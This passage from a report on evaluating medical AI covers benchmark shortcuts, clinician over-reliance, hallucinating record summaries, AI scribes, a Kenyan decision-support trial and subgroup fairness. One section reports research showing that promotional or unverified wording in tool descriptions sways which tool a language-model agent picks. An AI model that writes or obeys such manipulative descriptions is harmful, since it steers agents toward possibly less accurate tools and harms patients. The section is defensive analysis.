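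The hospital would also have to repeat the test after model updates, because the company that sells the product often rents the model from another company, which can update it while the product's name and description stay the same. Unlike a chest X-ray tool, a chatbot has no single alert threshold that a clinic can move to correct for an update. Delegates suggested that manufacturers tell users about important model updates and about hidden instructions that affect what the product can do.

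### Benchmark scores

The usual evidence that a language model is good at medicine is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered such questions to find out what the scores depend on. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case with one or more images.

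Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions. Most of the JAMA questions can apparently be answered from the text, so a high JAMA score is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing at random among the five options would give an expected accuracy of 20%.

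| Accuracy | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 46.3% |
| Without the image | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 33.7% | 3.4% |
| Without the image, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 31.4% | 33.7% | 0.6% |
| Without the image, all wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% | 20.0% | 17.1% | 2.3% |

Four of these models did much better than chance on questions they should not have been able to answer. They may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together. The last row supports the second explanation. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, so the original wrong options had helped the models pick the right one.

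GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer without the image, and the benchmark counts refusals as errors. A doctor would want the model to refuse in that situation. Every prompt also told the model to reply only with one of the options, which encouraged the guessing that the benchmark was used to criticise.

The evidence from reordering the options is weaker. GPT-5's fall from 37.7% to 32.0% is a difference of ten questions. Gu and colleagues report a drop for all the models, but o4-mini's score did not change. When the image was included, reordering raised the scores of the three strongest models by two to five points. The researchers attribute those rises partly to random variation, so falls of four to six points could be random too.

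In the most demanding test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret this as reliance on memorised links between images and answers. But both models still chose the newly correct option about half the time, which they could not have done by repeating the old answer. The researchers acknowledge that the replacement images may also have been harder to read.

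According to Topol (2026), *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026, in a version that also covers Claude 3.5. Topol wrote of the models, "They're not ready". Newer models have since superseded all of them, so the scores can't be used to predict how a current product would perform. The method is still useful, because a buyer can test any model by removing an image or shuffling the answer options.

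*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, along with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. It altered the patient's story rather than the image, for example by adding emotional language or contradictions. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score on the study's own scale by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98. In five of 40 cases with a contradiction, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement that the other three models kept. All four were equally steady at recognising which problem was most urgent. These tests can't show whether newer models still guess when an image is missing.

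Performance can also drop when the task is closer to clinical work. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark built from health records, case reports and consultations. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8%. The tasks and scoring differ, so the gap does not measure lost skill, but an exam score is a poor predictor of how well a model will handle hospital notes.

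Models made for medical use do not always outperform general-purpose ones. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a comparison between general-purpose models and two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. On licensing-exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the two specialised products scored 62.6% and 61.3%. Specialised models can do better on other tasks, such as drafting chest X-ray reports. Gu and colleagues list a specialised model, MedVERSA, with about twice GPT-5's score on a measure of whether the report contains the right findings.

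### Doctors who use a chatbot's advice

Clinical products usually advise a person who then decides, and benchmarks that test the model alone don't measure that decision. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, a research system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources.

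Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. A developer could fairly claim that the system made doctors more accurate.

The physicians still did worse than the system would have done alone. The published counts imply that CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians rejected some good advice and accepted some bad advice, and the citations affected both.

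| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician at first wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician at first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting CORA's citations was sensible on average. Its answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But when a wrong answer came with a source that seemed to back it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A product page that promises "source-linked answers" would be accurate, but the linked sources also made the wrong answers persuasive.

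The second row of the table rests on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. The questions were exam-style, and nobody was treating a patient. Still, the difference between 35% and 92% is far too large to be due to chance alone.

### Summaries inside the health record

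Hospitals already use language models to summarise patients' records. Epic sells such a tool for inpatients, and Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated it in a seven-hospital health system in an August 2026 preprint. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their results. The team split each summary into single facts and used an automated detector to flag hallucinations (invented content). The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries.

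The headline figure of 12% is a share of facts, not of summaries. The average summary contained about 60 facts, of which about seven were flagged, so the share of summaries with at least one flagged fact was probably much higher than 12%. The rate also counts a trivial slip and a wrong drug equally, so it doesn't measure how many summaries were dangerous.

The detector is also imperfect. It disagreed with physicians on nine of the 295 facts in a validation set (96.95% agreement). If disagreement were equally common elsewhere, the true rate would be between about 9% and 15%. But the validation set came from only five summaries, so the detector's error rate is uncertain.

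The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes contain a lot of repeated text and a good summary might need only a few of them, so the percentage matters less than whether the tool picked the right ones. In *From Flood to Focus* (2026), Inova Health System describes Epic's Inpatient Insights, apparently the same product, as synthesising clinically relevant summaries from an overwhelming volume of data. This gives little hint that the tool uses only some of the notes. A trial registration for Epic's outpatient summariser, reproduced by Syfrah, is more informative and describes it as covering "a subset of a patient's notes".

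The summaries also varied when the tool regenerated them, and only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Some of the changes may reflect new information in the record. Where they do not, two doctors who open the same chart an hour apart may read different accounts of the patient, and a hospital that checked one summary would not have checked the other.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. The second figure is concerning because a typical summary has about seven flagged facts. The MHRA workshop raised a related worry about TORTUS, that clinicians who find a tool accurate may stop checking its notes, which removes the safeguard that the tool's description depends on.

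Other evaluations have been more favourable. In a 10-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors used a custom system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of hospital stays. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports low potential for harm and less burnout, and epocrates (2026) adds that the measured time savings were modest. Physicians rated the summaries' safety, and they may miss invented details that a fact-by-fact comparison with the record would catch. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 133 of 208 summaries positively and 75 negatively. Their comments mentioned errors, missing information and excessive length.

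These results are hard to compare because there is no agreed definition of a good summary. When NYU Langone began building its own tool, the team found no consensus definition in the literature and spent weeks writing one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. They defined a good summary as "complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation free". A vendor's claim that its summaries are accurate is too vague to test without such a definition.

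### Time saved by note-writing tools

Developers usually market ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, as a way to save time. Microsoft advertised that its DAX Copilot saved an average of five minutes per encounter. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares this claim with several studies of scribes in use.

| Study | Tool | Result |
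|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial at UCLA, 238 physicians | DAX | Time in notes 1.7% lower than usual care (from 9.4% lower to 5.9% higher) |
| Same trial | Nabla | Time in notes 9.5% lower (from 17.2% to 1.8% lower) |
| Matched comparison, 99 clinicians | DAX | 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, with more after-hours work |
| Before and after, 332 physicians | Abridge | 5.1 to 4.2 minutes per note |

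In the matched comparison, clinicians had been spending 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation in the record, so a five-minute saving would have removed nearly all of it. Microsoft's figure may cover more than typing, such as time spent talking to the patient while writing, in which case the studies and the advertisement measured different things. But a hospital that budgets for five fewer minutes of note-writing per visit will not save that much.

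Low use explains part of the shortfall. Physicians in the UCLA trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of those who had one never used it. If the whole effect came from the visits where a scribe was used, Nabla's 9.5% reduction would be about 30% for each of them. That would save a minute and a half on a five-minute note, still well short of five minutes. The most favourable end of the range for DAX gives about the same saving. Nabla's apparent lead over DAX could be due to chance, because the two ranges overlap.

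Doctors' own impressions are not a reliable measure of how much time AI scribes save. In a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% felt they were spending less time on documentation, but their impressions did not match the measured changes. A vendor's satisfaction survey may therefore reflect a real benefit, such as less tiring work, without showing that the tool saves time. Savings were also concentrated among physicians who had been slow at documentation, so a department of fast writers can expect to save less than the average. A larger study across several sites, published in *JAMA* in 2026, also found modest reductions in documentation time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.

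### The Nairobi trial

AI Consult, which Penda's clinicians use during visits, is the most fully documented product in this section because researchers measured both the clinicians' work and the patients' health. Its feedback starts with a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician has to open the alert before continuing.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (July 2025) reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in a study of 39,849 visits. OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study and helped analyse it. According to the full paper, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, one diagnostic error was avoided for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool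 and treatment errors in about 55%.

The reviewers judged the written record, which the tool prompts clinicians to improve, so some of the drop in errors could reflect fuller notes for the same care. Finding fewer errors may therefore not mean that patients get noticeably better, even with error rates that high. Errors in history-taking, which depend most on what clinicians write down, fell by 32%, more than any other kind.

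OpenAI reported that 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said they were not feeling better eight days later. Chance could explain the difference, and OpenAI did not claim that patients did better. Its account also shows that the tool's effect on clinicians depended on training. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved 35% to 40% of the time, about as often as the comparison group would have. After Penda introduced coaching and recognition for good use, the rate fell to 20%. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching might see little change.

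The randomised trial that followed used patients' health as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

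News reports of the trial gave results that point in opposite directions. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while ReachMD gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. The results probably differ because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the busiest clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common where the tool group saw more patients, the raw rates would hide a benefit. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but it makes the 23% an estimate, and NPR's wording makes it sound like a count.

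The trial did support OpenAI's earlier claim about the quality of clinicians' work. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, or in how clinicians diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

Clinicians' response to the alerts may be part of the explanation. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. The panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases, which suggests that they ignored much sound advice.

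Other features of the trial would also make a benefit harder to detect. Clinicians in both groups worked side by side and could share what they had learned, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so there may have been less to improve than at an ordinary clinic. Failures were also rarer than expected. The researchers conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible. Their estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

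The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 people to establish such a benefit. Enrolling that many would take more than three years at the trial's rate. The first study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the trial used the May 2025 release, so Penda would probably have replaced the model being tested before a trial of that length ended.

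## AI agents that choose medical tools by their descriptions

Penda chose one tool for its clinicians to use at every visit, whereas an AI agent can choose a tool for each request. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, calling other software along the way. Before it starts, it receives a list of the tools it may use. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, this list gives only each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, point out that nothing restricts what the description can contain.

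Either the tool's developer or whoever connects the tool to the agent may write its description. A human buyer who notices that a description gives no age range can ask the vendor for one, but an agent normally has to choose during a task from what is on its list of tools.

### One chest X-ray request, step by step

*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a research agent that answers questions about chest X-rays. In the paper's example, a user uploads an X-ray and asks the agent to locate the main disease.

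| Step | What the agent does | What it has no evidence for beyond the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the list of tools | That each tool works on this kind of patient and image |
| 2 | Decides that it needs a diagnosis first and calls a classifier | That the classifier is more accurate than the other tools that could name a disease |
| 3 | Receives scores of 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for partial lung collapse | That 95 of 100 patients with such a score have an effusion |
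| 4 | Asks a second tool to locate the effusion and receives the coordinates of a box | That the tool would return no box if there were no effusion |
| 5 | Displays the box and answers that the X-ray shows clear signs of effusion | Nothing further, but any error from steps 2 to 4 is now in the answer |

The box looks like confirmation of the diagnosis. It is weak evidence, because the agent had told the second tool what to find.

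With its tools, MedRAX answered 63.1% of 2,500 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o, the model that runs it, working alone. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have favoured it. CheXagent, one of the specialist tools MedRAX can call, scored only 39.5% alone. A programmer adding a tool to MedRAX has to specify its inputs, outputs and capabilities but not its accuracy, so the agent can consult a tool less accurate than itself without any warning.

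### How wording changes the choice

To measure how much a tool's description affects whether models choose it, Faghih and colleagues gave models a request and two tools that did the same thing. They edited one tool's description and ran each of 258 requests twice, once with each tool listed first. Even when the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%.

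| Edit to the description | Use of the edited tool relative to the original, GPT-4.1 | Same, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Praising the tool and urging its use | 7.5 times | 7.8 times |
| Saying that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Adding an example of use | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Mentioning a famous company or person | 1.1 to 1.4 times | About the same |
| Several edits together | Over 11 times | Over 11 times |

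Editing the tool descriptions did not make the models more accurate. GPT-4.1 handled 81.0% of requests correctly with identical descriptions and 78.9% with the strongest single edit. The published version, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), compares 17 models, up from 10.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied real services from an online marketplace. They sorted 50 services into ten groups of five that do the same job, such as weather forecasting, and gave seven models 100 requests per group. They rotated the order of the list and measured bias within each group as:

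bias = ½ × (|p₁ − 1/5| + |p₂ − 1/5| + … + |p₅ − 1/5|)

Here p₁ is the share of requests for which the model chose the first service, and so on. The score is the share of choices that would have to change for the model to choose every service equally often. A model that always picked the same service would score 0.8. Average scores ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

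The best predictor of a service's share of choices was how closely its description matched the meaning of the request, but this and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation in share. When Blankenstein and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each group, about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted. After they trained a small model further on text full of one service's details, that service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

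Promotional wording had little consistent effect in BiasBusters, which seems to contradict Faghih and colleagues. But the marketplace sample was small, and probably few of its developers wrote their descriptions for AI agents, so it may have contained too little promotional text to show an effect.

Neither experiment was about medicine, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The tools in each comparison were interchangeable, so a biased choice did the user little harm. Medical tools that fit the same description can be very different. One sentence could describe all seven chest X-ray products that Maiter and colleagues tested, though their sensitivity varied widely. An agent could pick the least sensitive one because its vendor's description best matched the request.

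### Tools that fail on cases within their scope

Even an accurate description covers a type of task and cannot predict how the tool will do on a particular scan. Suppose tool A is right on 80 of 100 X-rays and tool B on 70, and B is right on 12 of the 20 that A gets wrong. Always using A gives 80 correct answers, but choosing the right tool for each X-ray would give 92. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, call this difference the Single-Oracle risk gap.

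In a test of six chest X-ray tools, choosing the ideal tool for each question gave much better results than always using the best single tool. The ideal is a generous benchmark because it assumes the chooser already knows the answer. If six tools answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one would be right 98% of the time, so the ideal chooser would score 98% even though every tool was guessing.

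The agent that Gan and colleagues trained to call several tools and weigh their answers is a better guide to what is achievable. They trained it on images from two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and tested it on held-out images from both and on images from four other collections.

| Accuracy | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | VinDr-CXR | RSNA | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 78.6% | 80.8% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 64.0% |
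| CheXzero, the best single tool on average | 76.3% | 74.6% | 90.4% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| Best tool for each disease | 80.1% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 49.2% | 73.4% |
| Majority vote, ties counted as healthy | 76.6% | 77.4% | 93.4% | 74.5% | 77.6% |
| Trained agent | 85.9% | 81.0% | 93.5% | 77.2% | 82.2% |

CheXagent was the best of the six tools on the first two collections and among the worst on the last two, although reading chest X-rays is within its scope in every collection. Accuracy can overstate the performance of tools that rarely report findings, but the trained agent led CheXzero by a similar margin on F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV (0.578 against 0.510).

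When tools contradict each other, an agent with no record of their past accuracy has little basis for choosing between them. Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, gave agents two tools and 618 questions about chest X-rays. When the tools disagreed and one was right, an agent built on MedRAX's method chose the right answer 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one example, an untrained agent accepted a wrong answer from the tool that gave the more detailed explanation.

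Huai and colleagues trained their own agent by trial and error, and it chose correctly on 63.8% of the questions where the tools disagreed. There were about 174 such questions, judging by the published percentages, so the agent's lead over the MedRAX method is about 11 questions and could be due to chance. Over all 618 questions, the agent scored 73.8%, against 70.2% for the better tool alone.

### Unfairness at each stage

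An agent can also treat groups of patients differently at several points between the request and the answer, beyond any differences within a single tool. Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, ran MedRAX with five language models on two sets of 2,500 and 2,000 questions. They compared men with women, and patients under 60 with older ones, at three stages.

| Stage | What they compared between groups | Notable result |
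|---|---|---|
| Tool exposure | Accuracy on the questions where the agent used a given tool | A gap of up to 50 percentage points with the tool that outlines organs |
| Tool transition | Which tool the agent called after which | More repeated calls to the locating tool for men and for older patients |
| Model reasoning | Quality and wording of the final answer | With Qwen3VL, a gap between age groups of about four hedging words per answer; under 0.3 with the other four models |

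Overall accuracy can hide such differences. With Qwen3VL on the first set of questions, accuracy differed by 2.1 points between the age groups, but the gap in equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups, was 20.8 points (95% interval 8.9 to 33.7).

Some of these gaps are probably noise. Xu and colleagues report the size of each gap without its direction, so chance alone produces a gap above zero. Even with no real difference, accuracy would typically differ by a point or two between groups of 1,250 questions. The 50-point gap covers only the questions on which the agent used one tool, which may be few.

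A large gap between groups at one stage does not prove that the tool used there caused it. On the second set of questions, the largest gaps were for the visualizer, which displays images and makes no diagnosis. The agent may have called it on harder questions for one group than for the other. Xu and colleagues' method is useful for deciding where to look, but testing whether a tool caused the gap would require running the same questions with that tool removed or replaced.

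### Possible remedies

A hospital could attach a measured performance record to each tool on the agent's list. The closest test of this is Gan and colleagues' "best tool for each disease" method, which did well on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR but averaged slightly less than CheXzero over all six collections. On the RSNA pneumonia images its score was identical to CheXagent's, so it had probably picked CheXagent for pneumonia based on results from elsewhere. A useful record would therefore have to come from the hospital's own patients. It would also have to come from somebody other than the vendor, since Faghih and colleagues found that adding unverified figures to a description, such as the number of users, raised GPT-4.1's use of the tool by 11% to 29%.

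The evidence is better for trial calls on cases with known answers, since both trained agents learned this way and beat the best single tool. The method needs many labelled cases. When Gan and colleagues used a tenth of their training data, average accuracy on three collections fell from 77.8% to 74.9%. Limiting the agent to one tool per image lowered accuracy to 70.3%, with results almost identical to CheXagent's. The agent had apparently settled on the tool that did best in training, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing several tools' answers. Three tools gave 77.6%, nearly as good as all six.

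Cross-checks between tools need no training. In Gan and colleagues' test, a simple majority vote beat the best single tool, but only when a tie counted as healthy. Counting ties as disease cut the vote's average accuracy from 77.6% to 70.9%, though a hospital worried about missed disease might well prefer to count them that way. In *CXRAgent* (2025), the agent instead compares each tool's conclusion with the image and grades its confidence as high, medium or low. If the grade is low, the agent calls a similar tool with a different design. The checking model can be wrong too, and agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they were trained on the same images. MedRAX's classifier and locating tool, for example, were both trained on MIMIC-CXR.

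Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering out tools that can't do the job and then choosing at random among the rest. Their filter almost never kept an unsuitable tool, though it dropped about 11% of suitable ones. Random choice is fair to competing vendors, but when medical tools differ in accuracy, it would send some patients to the less accurate ones.

Choosing better tools would solve only part of the problem. *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* reports that restricting agents to the correct tools brought only modest gains on 427 general tasks, because many failures happened after the agent chose a tool. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in five fields, including medicine, and even the best model used its tools properly only 86.3% of the time. Other models skipped a necessary tool, ignored its result or made one up. A tool can also return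 incomplete output without an error message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools from the ToolUniverse collection, traced most of the failures it confirmed to problems that arose before the agent interpreted the result, though its sample was not representative.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test sets. Gan and colleagues call for prospective testing with clinicians before anyone deploys their agent, and Fallahpour and colleagues leave clinical validation of MedRAX to future work. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) comes closer to hospital conditions by disrupting tools in 255 tasks built on patient records. In some tasks the agent receives another patient's data. In others, a request to change the record times out, and the agent has to work out whether the change went through before trying again. A hospital could go further by running the agent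 silently on its own patients and logging every tool call. The hospital could then see how often the agent chose a tool that had done worse in the hospital's own tests.

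## Claims and measured performance across patient groups

A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients can still miss a serious failure if it calculates only one figure for all of them. In a constructed example, 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The tool finds 855 of the 900 (95%) and 50 of the 100 (50%). Its overall sensitivity is 90.5%, so the developer can accurately advertise a figure above 90% for a tool that misses half the minority patients with the disease. A developer judged on the overall figure also has little reason to fix the problem, because one extra percentage point in the majority raises that figure as much as nine extra points in the minority.

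Results for one characteristic at a time can also hide a failure. Suppose a tool finds 95% of ill White men and Black women but only 85% of ill Black men and White women. If the four groups are the same size, its sensitivity is 90% for men, for women, for Black patients and for White patients. Evaluators can catch such a failure by looking at sex and race together. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that sort emergency patients by urgency.

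### How many patients a subgroup result needs

Few of the FDA's public files include results by subgroup, and those results may rest on very few patients. If a tool finds 18 of 20 ill patients in a group, its sensitivity there is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. If it finds 180 of 200, the sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. A developer could report 90% in both cases, but only the larger test rules out a sensitivity of 75%.

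Large subgroups are hard to collect. If a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients and 5% of the group has the disease, a study needs about 80,000 patients to find 200 from that group who have it.

### Sepsis scores by race, ethnicity and sex

The two large 2026 tests of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had enough patients for some of these comparisons. Dutta and colleagues reported these results using the Sepsis-3 definition at Mass General Brigham.

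| Group | Encounters with sepsis | Share with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 495 | 2.1% | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| White | 4,520 | 3.3% | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Asian | 209 | 3.0% | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Multiracial or other | 36 | 1.6% | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Hispanic | 527 | 1.7% | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Not Hispanic | 5,004 | 3.1% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Women | 2,605 | 2.4% | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Men | 3,227 | 3.6% | 0.88 | 0.24 |

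AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. It was almost the same for Black and White patients, so the higher AUROC for Black patients did not come with more reliable alerts. The low AUPRC of 0.16 for multiracial and other patients is uncertain, since it comes from 36 cases and its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.32.

AUROC was mostly higher in groups where sepsis was rarer. The pattern was much stronger when Dutta and colleagues sorted patients by urgency on arrival. AUROC was 0.95 for less urgent patients, 0.1% of whom had sepsis, and 0.74 for those needing immediate care, 18.2% of whom had it. The difference between AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88 may therefore reflect case mix more than how well the model works for each race. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025)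 warns more generally that differences between groups in health and characteristics can by themselves produce differences in measured performance. Asian patients fit the pattern less well, since sepsis was nearly as common among them as among White patients but their AUROC was 0.91.

Wong and colleagues audited the model's fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity at their four health systems. Recorded sepsis was more common in older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients. Performance closely followed the sepsis rate, and the researchers saw no major departure from that trend to suggest that the model favoured or disadvantaged any group. The audit compared AUROCs and typical scores, but not sensitivity or PPV at the alert threshold. Some groups were also too small for firm conclusions. At MetroHealth, for example, only seven patients in the "other" race category had sepsis.

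A higher AUROC in a group does not necessarily mean better care for it, partly because AUROC does not depend on the alert threshold. Suppose a model gives one group's ill patients scores between 25 and 35 and its well patients scores below 20. The model ranks these patients perfectly, so the group's AUROC is 1, but at a hospital that alerts at 40, none of the group's ill patients triggers an alert.

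The definition of illness can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 depends on clinicians ordering cultures and antibiotics, so untreated cases are counted as patients without sepsis. Suppose 100 people in a group have sepsis and clinicians overlook 20 of them. If the tool flags 60 of the 80 treated patients and five of the 20 overlooked ones, its recorded sensitivity is 75% but its true sensitivity is 65%. White patients had a higher recorded rate of sepsis than Black patients at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites (4.9% against 3.0% at Emory, for example). Differences in age or in reasons for visiting could explain this, and so could clinicians missing more sepsis in Black patients, but the recorded rates can't show which.

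### Eye screening by ethnicity and age

Rudnicka and colleagues designed their comparison of eye-screening products to measure differences between ethnic groups. They calculated that they needed 200,000 screening visits to get similarly precise results for White, Black and South Asian patients on proliferative disease, the most serious kind. Even that many visits included only 1,978 with proliferative disease. The eight products gave these results for all disease that needs referral, excluding ungradable images.

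| System | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | Sensitivity, South Asian | False positives, White | False positives, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
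| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% |

Among 1,000 White patients who need referral, DRISTi would miss about 90, and among 1,000 Black patients who need referral, about 161. Its overall sensitivity of 87.2% does not show this difference. DRISTi and Retmarker flagged Black patients less often than White patients, whether or not they needed referral, so a lower threshold for Black patients might narrow the gap in sensitivity but produce more false positives. EyeArt and MONA flagged Black patients more often in both cases. OphtAI and Remidio found a smaller share of the Black patients who needed referral and flagged a larger share of those who did not, so changing the threshold could improve one of these figures only by worsening the other. Some false positives are people with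 mild retinopathy that does not need referral, and the proportion of such people may differ between groups.

Some eye software works worse for Black patients and some works better, so a screening programme needs the figures for the product it is buying.

Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that performance was equitable across population groups for medium- and high-risk disease. That conclusion is fair, because a product's sensitivity for those stages usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Most of the variation was in detecting mild retinopathy with signs of damage in the central retina. A developer could accurately claim equal performance on sight-threatening disease even if its product missed more early disease in one ethnic group than in others.

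Age made a larger difference for some products. MONA's sensitivity was 90.2% for patients under 30 and 76.2% for those aged 75 or over, while DRISTi's rose from 79.4% to 88.9%. Human graders also do worse with older patients, probably because cataracts and small pupils make the photographs less clear. In records from two London programmes, the first human grader referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with active proliferative disease but 91.7% of those aged 75 or over. Comparing software with human graders in each group is therefore a better test of whether the software would widen a gap than comparing its results between groups.

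How a study handles ungradable images also affects measured performance. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted patients with ungradable images as needing referral, MONA flagged only 59.1% of such patients aged 75 or over.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

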